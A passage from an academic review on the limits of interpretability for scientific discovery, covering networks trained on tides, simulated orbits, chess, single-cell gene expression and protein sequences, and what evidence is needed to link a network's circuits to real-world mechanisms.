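Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a reason to expect such correspondences. They understand structure as whatever lets a short description reproduce many observations. For example, someone who knows the equation for an ideal pendulum and its starting position can reproduce every later position without storing them all. The world has such structure because it follows natural laws, and training data inherit it. A network trained on random labels can memorise them but has nothing to generalise from. They argue that a network that does well on new data must have learned or approximated some of the world's structure.

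The argument supports the claim that the tide network has learned something real, because the 12.42-hour cycle will continue next year. It does not show how much of the world's structure a network learns. Gravity gives a single short description of tides, orbits and falling stones, but it is little use to a network given the water level in only one harbour, because a few cycles predict that level just as well. The way people collect data also adds structure to them. Doctors' habits and the conventions of dating photographs are regularities in the world, but not the ones the researchers wanted to explain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves acknowledge that some networks memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb.

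Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, conclude more pessimistically that interpretability research is about the model and not the world. They argue that ordinary training rewards accurate predictions regardless of how the network organises what it has learned, so researchers who study the network afterwards may find no explanatory structure to extract. Their evidence is the mixed record of networks trained on biological and physical data.

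Their remedy is to encourage such structure during training. They regard a good explanation as a small collection of mechanisms that accounts for many observations, and represent a mechanism as a pair:

m = (V, f)

Here V is a set of entities with their properties, and f is the activity that changes them, much as in Machamer and colleagues' definition. The proposed network would build a library of such mechanisms and combine them to explain new observations, instead of learning each prediction task separately. If it had to predict orbits as well as tides, it would be rewarded for learning a mechanism for gravity, because that one mechanism could replace many cycles. The network would also help design experiments.

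The proposal identifies a real weakness of ordinary training, but the evidence does not show that explanatory structure has to be built in. Failures in some networks do not show that others contain nothing worth extracting, and researchers can find out only by examining them. Building in reusable mechanisms also does not guarantee that they are the right ones. A network trained only on existing school grades could have a distinct module in which language skill improves maths, and that module could still be wrong. McCormick's problem therefore applies to modular networks too, unless they also learn from experiments.

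### Circuits as a source of hypotheses

Hu and colleagues take an intermediate position, treating a mechanism found in a network as a source of hypotheses about the domain. They describe two connected cycles of research. In one, researchers refine their account of the network until it is precise enough to make predictions. In the other, they test what that account suggests about the domain with new data, measurements or experiments. These tests should be independent of the interpretability work and, where possible, of the network itself.

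Independence matters because further study of the network could repeat the same error. If Deep Patient tracks doctors' decisions, more patching experiments on it, or a second network trained on the same records, would probably give the same misleading picture. A clinical trial or a long-term study of patients could show that it was wrong.

A precise description of a circuit can help researchers choose which test to run. If they find that the network adds a cycle of 12.42 hours, they can look for something outside the harbour with the same period. They would not know where to look if they knew only that the network had learned something about the tides. On this view, a network that has learned only patterns can still contribute to a discovery if it reveals a pattern that people had missed.

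### Where the two questions meet

How a network works can't be entirely separated from the world, because most labels for its parts refer to something outside it. For example, a researcher who says that a component "detects negation" is relating the component to language, since negation is a property of sentences. A complete numerical list of the component's inputs and outputs would not mention negation.

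Under Jacqueline Harding's conditions, a component represents negation if it carries information about negation, the network uses that information, and the component can signal negation when there is none.

Suppose a model classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and one of its components is active in 95 of 100 sentences with a negation and in 5 of 100 without one. If the two kinds of sentence are equally common, finding the component active raises the probability of a negation from 50% to 95%, so the first condition holds. The second holds if blocking the component makes the model classify "not good" as positive. The third holds if the component becomes active for "not only good but brilliant" and the model then misclassifies the review as negative.

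Philosophers dispute some of the details. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that for Fred Dretske, a state such as the presence of smoke can carry the information that there is a fire only if there is one. A false alarm would then carry no such information, so allowing for misrepresentation requires either a looser notion of information or treating representation as more than carrying information. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts versions of the first two conditions but leaves out the third. It also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which is reasonable for engineers but not for a general theory.

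Even when all three conditions hold, they establish rather little about the world. The first shows that the activations and the property are correlated in the sentences tested. The second concerns what happens inside the network. The third adds a standard by which the network can be wrong. None of them shows the property's causes or effects.

A component of the storm-forecasting network might carry information about air pressure, affect the forecast, and lead to wrong forecasts when the barometer is faulty. It would then meet Harding's conditions for representing low pressure. But this would not show that low pressure causes storms, since the network would forecast equally well if something else caused both the low pressure and the storms.

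It may even be unclear whether the component represents the air pressure or the position of the barometer's needle. When the barometer sticks, the component has either misrepresented the pressure or correctly represented the needle. If the two always agree in the data, the activations carry information about both, so the first condition isn't enough to tell which one the component represents. Researchers have to find or create cases in which needle and pressure differ, and even then the answer may depend on what the component is supposed to represent.

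The tide network also supports this conclusion. The part that computes the 12.42-hour cycle carries information about the Moon's position, and the network uses that information. If the Moon's orbit changed, that part would still indicate where the Moon would have been on its old orbit. The network therefore arguably represents the Moon, although it contains nothing about gravity.

### What has to be added to a circuit

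The evidence needed depends on the claim, as the tides show:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The network uses a 12.42-hour cycle | Interventions on the network |
| The sea in this harbour has such a cycle | Tide measurements that played no part in training |
| The cycle follows the Moon | Observations of the Moon as well as the tides |
| The Moon's gravity causes the cycle | Evidence that the tides respond to changes in the Moon's pull, and that rival causes do not account for this |

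Only the first claim is about the network. To support a claim about what a part of the circuit stands for, researchers also have to compare that part with an independent measurement of the thing it supposedly stands for. The comparison should include cases in which either the thing or its usual signs are present without the other, such as patients who are ill but whose doctors have ordered no tests.

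A claim that the circuit's steps mirror a causal process in the world requires more. The circuit has to give the right answers about changes to the target system, and not only about changes to the network. This can be written in the same form as causal abstraction, with the target system in place of the network and the circuit in place of the algorithm:

τ(target after i) = circuit after ω(i)

Here, i is a change to the target system, ω translates it into a change to the circuit, and τ translates the state of the target into values of the circuit's variables. For the school grades, i could be a course of tutoring. The equation should hold for the intermediate variables as well as the final prediction, since otherwise the circuit might reach the right result through steps that differ from the target's.

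Scientists can't change the Moon's mass, but they can use natural changes in its distance from the Earth, which varies between about 363,000 and 405,000 kilometres in a typical month. The Moon's tide-raising force falls with the cube of the distance, so it is nearly 40% stronger when the Moon is closest than when it is farthest away. If the Moon's gravity drives the tides, they should tend to be larger when it is close. One rival hypothesis is that the water in this harbour naturally sloshes back and forth every 12.42 hours, like water in a bath. If that were the explanation, there would be no reason to expect larger tides when the Moon is near, or the same cycle in harbours of different shapes.

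The two-cycle circuit can't predict the effect of the Moon's distance, because it has no variable for distance. It would explain the tides only if someone added the Moon, the Earth and the force between them. The period found in the circuit suggested the hypothesis, but the cause and the evidence for it came from physics and astronomy. The hypothesis would have been just as well supported if the researchers had found the period by misreading the network.

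## What networks trained on scientific data have shown

When researchers train a network on simulated planets, they know which law produced the data, so they can check whether a network that predicts the planets' motion has also learned that law. Biologists know only some of the mechanisms in cells and proteins, so a network trained on biological data is harder to check but might reveal unknown mechanisms.

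### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. The network was given the planets' positions at regular intervals and predicted the next ones. On solar systems outside its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

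Predicting orbits well doesn't require Newton's mechanics. Kepler predicted orbits very accurately by treating them as ellipses, decades before Newton explained the elliptical shape with a force. To find out whether the network had learned Newton's mechanics, Vafa and colleagues tested its behaviour instead of looking for a circuit. They trained it a little further on a few examples of a new task and observed how it predicted the rest.

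In Newton's mechanics, the planets' motion depends on their state, meaning their masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A network that had learned this should treat similar states alike. The researchers made 100 small datasets in which the right answer was a simple function of the state. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

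They then asked it for the force itself, which according to Newton is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. After seeing 1% of the forces on the planets of our own solar system, the network predicted the others poorly. The researchers also trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits, on its predictions. For one sample of solar systems, the search returned a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. For another, it returned sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Five samples gave five different formulas, and none was Newton's.

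The network may not contain any of these formulas. Symbolic regression returns the best fit it can find, even when the predictions are poor, so the odd results mainly show that the predicted forces followed no simple law. The search itself worked, since it recovered Newton's law for every sample when Vafa and colleagues applied it to a simple model that had received the true state.

### Two ways to predict a planet

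For Posner and colleagues, this is the starkest example of the gap between prediction and explanation. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined the same network in *From Kepler to Newton* to find out what had gone wrong. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token, so at the start of training two neighbouring positions were as unrelated as two distant ones. Even after training, a linear probe could recover only 86% of the variation in the coordinates from the tokens' vectors, and a circular orbit looked like four blurred clouds. Without accurate positions, the network couldn't compute the distance between bodies or the force.

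Liu and colleagues trained new networks that received the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added noise to the inputs during training, which made the networks less sensitive to small errors. These networks predicted orbits well, but what they represented depended on how many past positions they received. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered 99.8% of the variation in the ellipse's dimensions and about 90% of the variation in the force. With only two positions, the probes recovered about 90% for the ellipse and 99.9% for the force.

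Some arithmetic shows why. Over a short time step,

next position ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)²

Without gravity, a planet would repeat its last movement, which gives the first two terms. Gravity supplies the acceleration. A network given only two positions can't predict the next one well unless it computes the acceleration or something equivalent. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. The ellipse also gave better predictions, because it is less sensitive to errors in single positions. Training for accuracy alone therefore favours Kepler's method, as Posner and colleagues would expect. But an ordinary transformer could represent the force when it was given fewer past positions, without the library of mechanisms they propose.

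The formula also weakens the evidence from probes. Rearranged, it gives the acceleration as a weighted sum of the previous, current and next positions. A probe could therefore recover the force from any layer that holds all three, even if the network never used the force to find the next position. A stronger test would be to transfer the encoded force from one orbit's run to another's and check whether the predicted position moves by the right amount. Because the mass was the same in every simulation, the networks could learn how gravity weakens with distance but not how it depends on mass.

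This rediscovery depended on knowing the answer. Liu and colleagues tried a memory of two positions because Newton's equation needs only two, and they acknowledge that probing can detect only what researchers already know to look for.

### Othello and chess

Researchers also know the rules behind the data in games. Vafa and colleagues tested networks trained on transcripts of Othello, in which two players place discs on a 64-square board. The networks nearly always produced legal moves. When the researchers trained one of them further to reconstruct the board, it often got squares wrong, but the reconstruction frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real board, so the network had retained only as much information about the board as legal moves require.

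AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's activations for concepts that people might not know. They looked for directions that distinguish the line of play AlphaZero chose from lines it considered and rejected. They kept a direction only if it was uncommon in human games and they could teach it to a weaker version of the program using example positions.

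They then tested the concepts on four top grandmasters. Each player solved puzzles built around the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles. Four people are too few to estimate the benefit precisely, and they may have learned AlphaZero's general style instead of particular concepts. Comparing them with players who had studied its moves in unrelated positions would help show which they learned.

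AlphaZero's concepts are real knowledge, but of a formal game. The rules alone determine which positions lead to a win, so a claim about a good plan would be true even if nobody had ever played chess. AlphaZero also trained on the game itself, so it avoids the link uncertainty that affects Deep Patient, and anyone can test a concept by playing on from the position. The experiment with the grandmasters shows an empirical fact, that people can learn from such examples, but it doesn't show that a network trained on measurements would find the causes behind them.

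### Genes that rise and fall together

Proteins called transcription factors raise or lower the activity of particular genes in a cell. If two genes are often active together, one may regulate the other, or a third gene may regulate both. The correlation alone doesn't show which is true, as with the barometer and the storm.

Geneformer and scGPT are transformers, each trained on measurements of gene activity from about 30 million cells. Their tokens are genes, so a strong attention link between two genes could be read as evidence that one regulates the other. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested this reading against experiments in which biologists had turned down one gene at a time and measured the others. If attention reflects regulation, the genes that change should be those with strong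 links to the one turned down.

When biologists turned down a gene, Geneformer's attention scored 0.704 at identifying which other genes changed, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Simple correlation between the genes' activity scored 0.703, so training on 30 million cells had added almost nothing on this task. Statistics that ignore which gene was turned down did much better. How much a gene's activity usually varies scored 0.88 alone, probably because a highly variable gene is likely to change whichever gene is turned down. Combining three such statistics gave 0.895, and adding attention changed that score by less than 0.001.

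In retinal cells, attention did score higher than correlation, 0.75 to 0.66, but the simple statistics scored 0.94, and attention again added almost nothing to them. Kendiukhov also ablated the 50 of Geneformer's 324 heads whose attention best matched a database of known regulation. The score did not fall significantly, whereas ablating 20 random heads lowered it slightly. Attention in some later layers matched the database fairly well, so it contains some information about regulation, but that information did not help predict the effects of an intervention.

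### Whether the model or the method failed

Vafa and colleagues showed that their search for a formula could find Newton's law. Kendiukhov acknowledges that nobody has similarly shown that the procedure can recover known regulation under realistic conditions, so the procedure could be at fault. Attention is also only one part of a transformer, and the model might store information about regulation elsewhere.

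In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find more than 82,000 features in the residual stream across Geneformer's 18 layers. About half of them matched known groups of genes, such as those involved in cell division. Removing one of these features typically changed the model's predictions for the feature's own group of genes 2.4 times as much as its predictions for other genes.

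In 92 of 100 experiments in which biologists had reduced a gene's activity, at least one of the model's features changed. But for the 48 genes known to be transcription factors, the features that changed matched the gene's known targets in only three cases. The features respond to a change in the cell but rarely show which genes that change should affect.

Kendiukhov trained another autoencoder on cells from more tissues to test whether the first one had caused the poor result. The new one matched five transcription factors, none of them among the original three. Kendiukhov concludes that the limit lies in Geneformer itself. The result makes it less likely that the problem was too few kinds of cell in the first autoencoder's training data, but a different kind of autoencoder might still do better. The database of known targets is also incomplete, so some correct responses may have been counted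 as failures.

*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) traces how features in Geneformer and scGPT influence one another from layer to layer. The resulting circuits correctly predicted whether turning down one gene would raise or lower another gene's activity 56.4% of the time, slightly better than chance. Because the circuits come from interventions on the models, they may describe the models correctly but cells poorly.

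Testing the models' own predictions avoids the question of whether an interpretability method works. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven models, including Geneformer and scGPT, with deliberately crude rules. In one test the models had to predict what happens when biologists increase the activity of two genes at once. The simple rule just adds up the two separate effects:

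prediction = (level with A) + (level with B) − (normal level)

For a gene with a normal level of 5 that rises to 7 with A and to 6 with B, the rule predicts 7 + 6 − 5 = 8. Every model had a larger average error than this rule. The rule can't predict cases where two genes together have an unexpected effect. In a separate test of those cases, no model did better than assuming that nothing changes. For single genes that the models had not seen altered, no model consistently did better than predicting the average outcome of the other experiments.

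Later comparisons are less one-sided. *Systema* also found that simple averages performed about as well as scGPT and two other models on ten datasets. But *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026) reports that the ranking of models depends on the dataset and the measure. A review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, describes the question as undecided because foundation models do better by some measures.

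The weak predictions, together with the studies of attention and features, make it more likely that the models lack the mechanism than that every method missed it. They don't prove it, partly because some models, including Geneformer, were not designed for this task and needed an extra output stage. A stronger test would use simulated cells whose regulation the researchers had specified. They could train the same kind of transformer on these cells until it predicted interventions correctly, then check whether the interpretability methods found the regulation. If the methods did, finding nothing in Geneformer would be stronger evidence that it hadn't learned the mechanism.

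The training data may explain the failure. Geneformer and scGPT learned from unaltered cells, and data from such cells are consistent with many different patterns of gene regulation. In the comparison by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, the most accurate model was a simple linear one that had first learned from interventions on another type of cell.

### Known biology in protein models

Proteins are chains of amino acids, and protein language models learn to fill in missing amino acids much as language models predict words. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the smallest version of one such model, ESM-2. They compared the features with Swiss-Prot, a database in which biologists label parts of proteins, such as sites that bind other molecules. ESM-2 was trained on sequences without these labels, so the labels are independent evidence of what its features respond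 to.

The comparison needed a suitable score. A feature may respond to just two amino acids in a labelled region that is hundreds long. Simon and Zou therefore used

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of the feature's responses that fall inside a labelled region, and recall is the share of labelled regions in which it responds at least once. The feature with two amino acids gets full marks for recall this way, but only about 1% if every amino acid counts. They called it a match if the score was above 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins.

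In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a label, compared with at most 46 neurons. The features covered 143 kinds of label, and the neurons covered 15. The gap is partly because each layer has 10,240 features and only 320 neurons. At best, about 25% of a layer's features and 14% of its neurons matched a label.

A control with shuffled weights is more convincing. Autoencoders trained on the shuffled network still found hundreds of features that matched single amino acids, but none that matched the more complex labels. Comparing features with a biological database therefore distinguished the trained network from the shuffled one, whereas the automatic scores that Heap and colleagues examined often failed to distinguish trained networks from random ones.

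Simon and Zou also intervened on a few features. In collagen, every third amino acid is glycine, and some features respond to this pattern. Increasing such a feature at one glycine made the model more likely to predict another glycine three places later. The model therefore uses these features, but Simon and Zou did not test the features for binding sites. The review *From conservation scores to language models* reports earlier work in which up to 51% of attention in protein models fell on binding sites, compared with a background frequency of 4.8%. This doesn't prove that the models rely on those sites either.

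These results rediscover known facts, and they are more about where things are than how they work. A feature can locate a binding site without representing the forces that hold a molecule there. Simon and Zou cite evidence that protein models mostly store patterns of amino acids that evolution has preserved together. Such a pattern can reliably indicate a binding site, just as a mole's appearance can reliably indicate cancer.

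### Candidates for discovery

A feature sometimes responds to a protein that lacks the expected label. This may be a mistake by the model or a gap in the database. One of Simon and Zou's features responded strongly to proteins with a short motif called a Nudix box, and all but one of these proteins had the label in Swiss-Prot. The exception was a real omission, since a second database, InterPro, already listed a Nudix motif in that protein.

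Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025), in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, automated this kind of search, combining several databases with comparisons of protein structure. The table lists their results with the other findings that went beyond existing labels or examples.

| Source | Finding | Outside check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Zou | A Nudix box missing from Swiss-Prot | Listed in another database | Known fact recovered |
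| Silberg and colleagues | At least 491 missing labels for a protein's overall shape | Recognisable structural motifs | Known shapes assigned to more proteins |
| Simon and Zou | Binding sites in bacterial enzymes | Similarity to a protein with labelled sites | Hypothesis that needs validation |
| Schut and colleagues | Chess concepts uncommon in human play | Puzzles solved by four grandmasters | New knowledge of a formal game |

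New labels can help biologists even when the kind of structure is familiar. Silberg and colleagues also matched more than 8,000 proteins from environmental samples to better-known ones, which suggests where to look for their functions. Claiming to have found a new mechanism would go further. Adams et al. (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, found features that help predict a protein's properties but match no known function, and offer these as hypotheses about unknown mechanisms.

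Such features have no labels to check against, so someone has to describe them, and researchers increasingly use a language model to do this. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a model that predicts protein structure, warns that these descriptions can sound coherent and be false. For example, a description might attribute a feature to a motif at one end of the protein chain when the feature also occurs at the other end. The study therefore turns each description into a prediction that could fail. Testing the prediction checks whether the description fits the feature, which is still a question about the model.

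*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* studies nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Some features in its model are associated with a high melting temperature, the temperature at which the protein unfolds. These features respond to amino acids already known to be stabilising and to others that nobody had linked to stability. These other amino acids might hold the protein together, or they might just be common in families of nanobodies that are stable for another reason. To find out, biologists could replace one of them, measure the new melting temperature, and compare the result with that of replacements at positions where the features don't respond.
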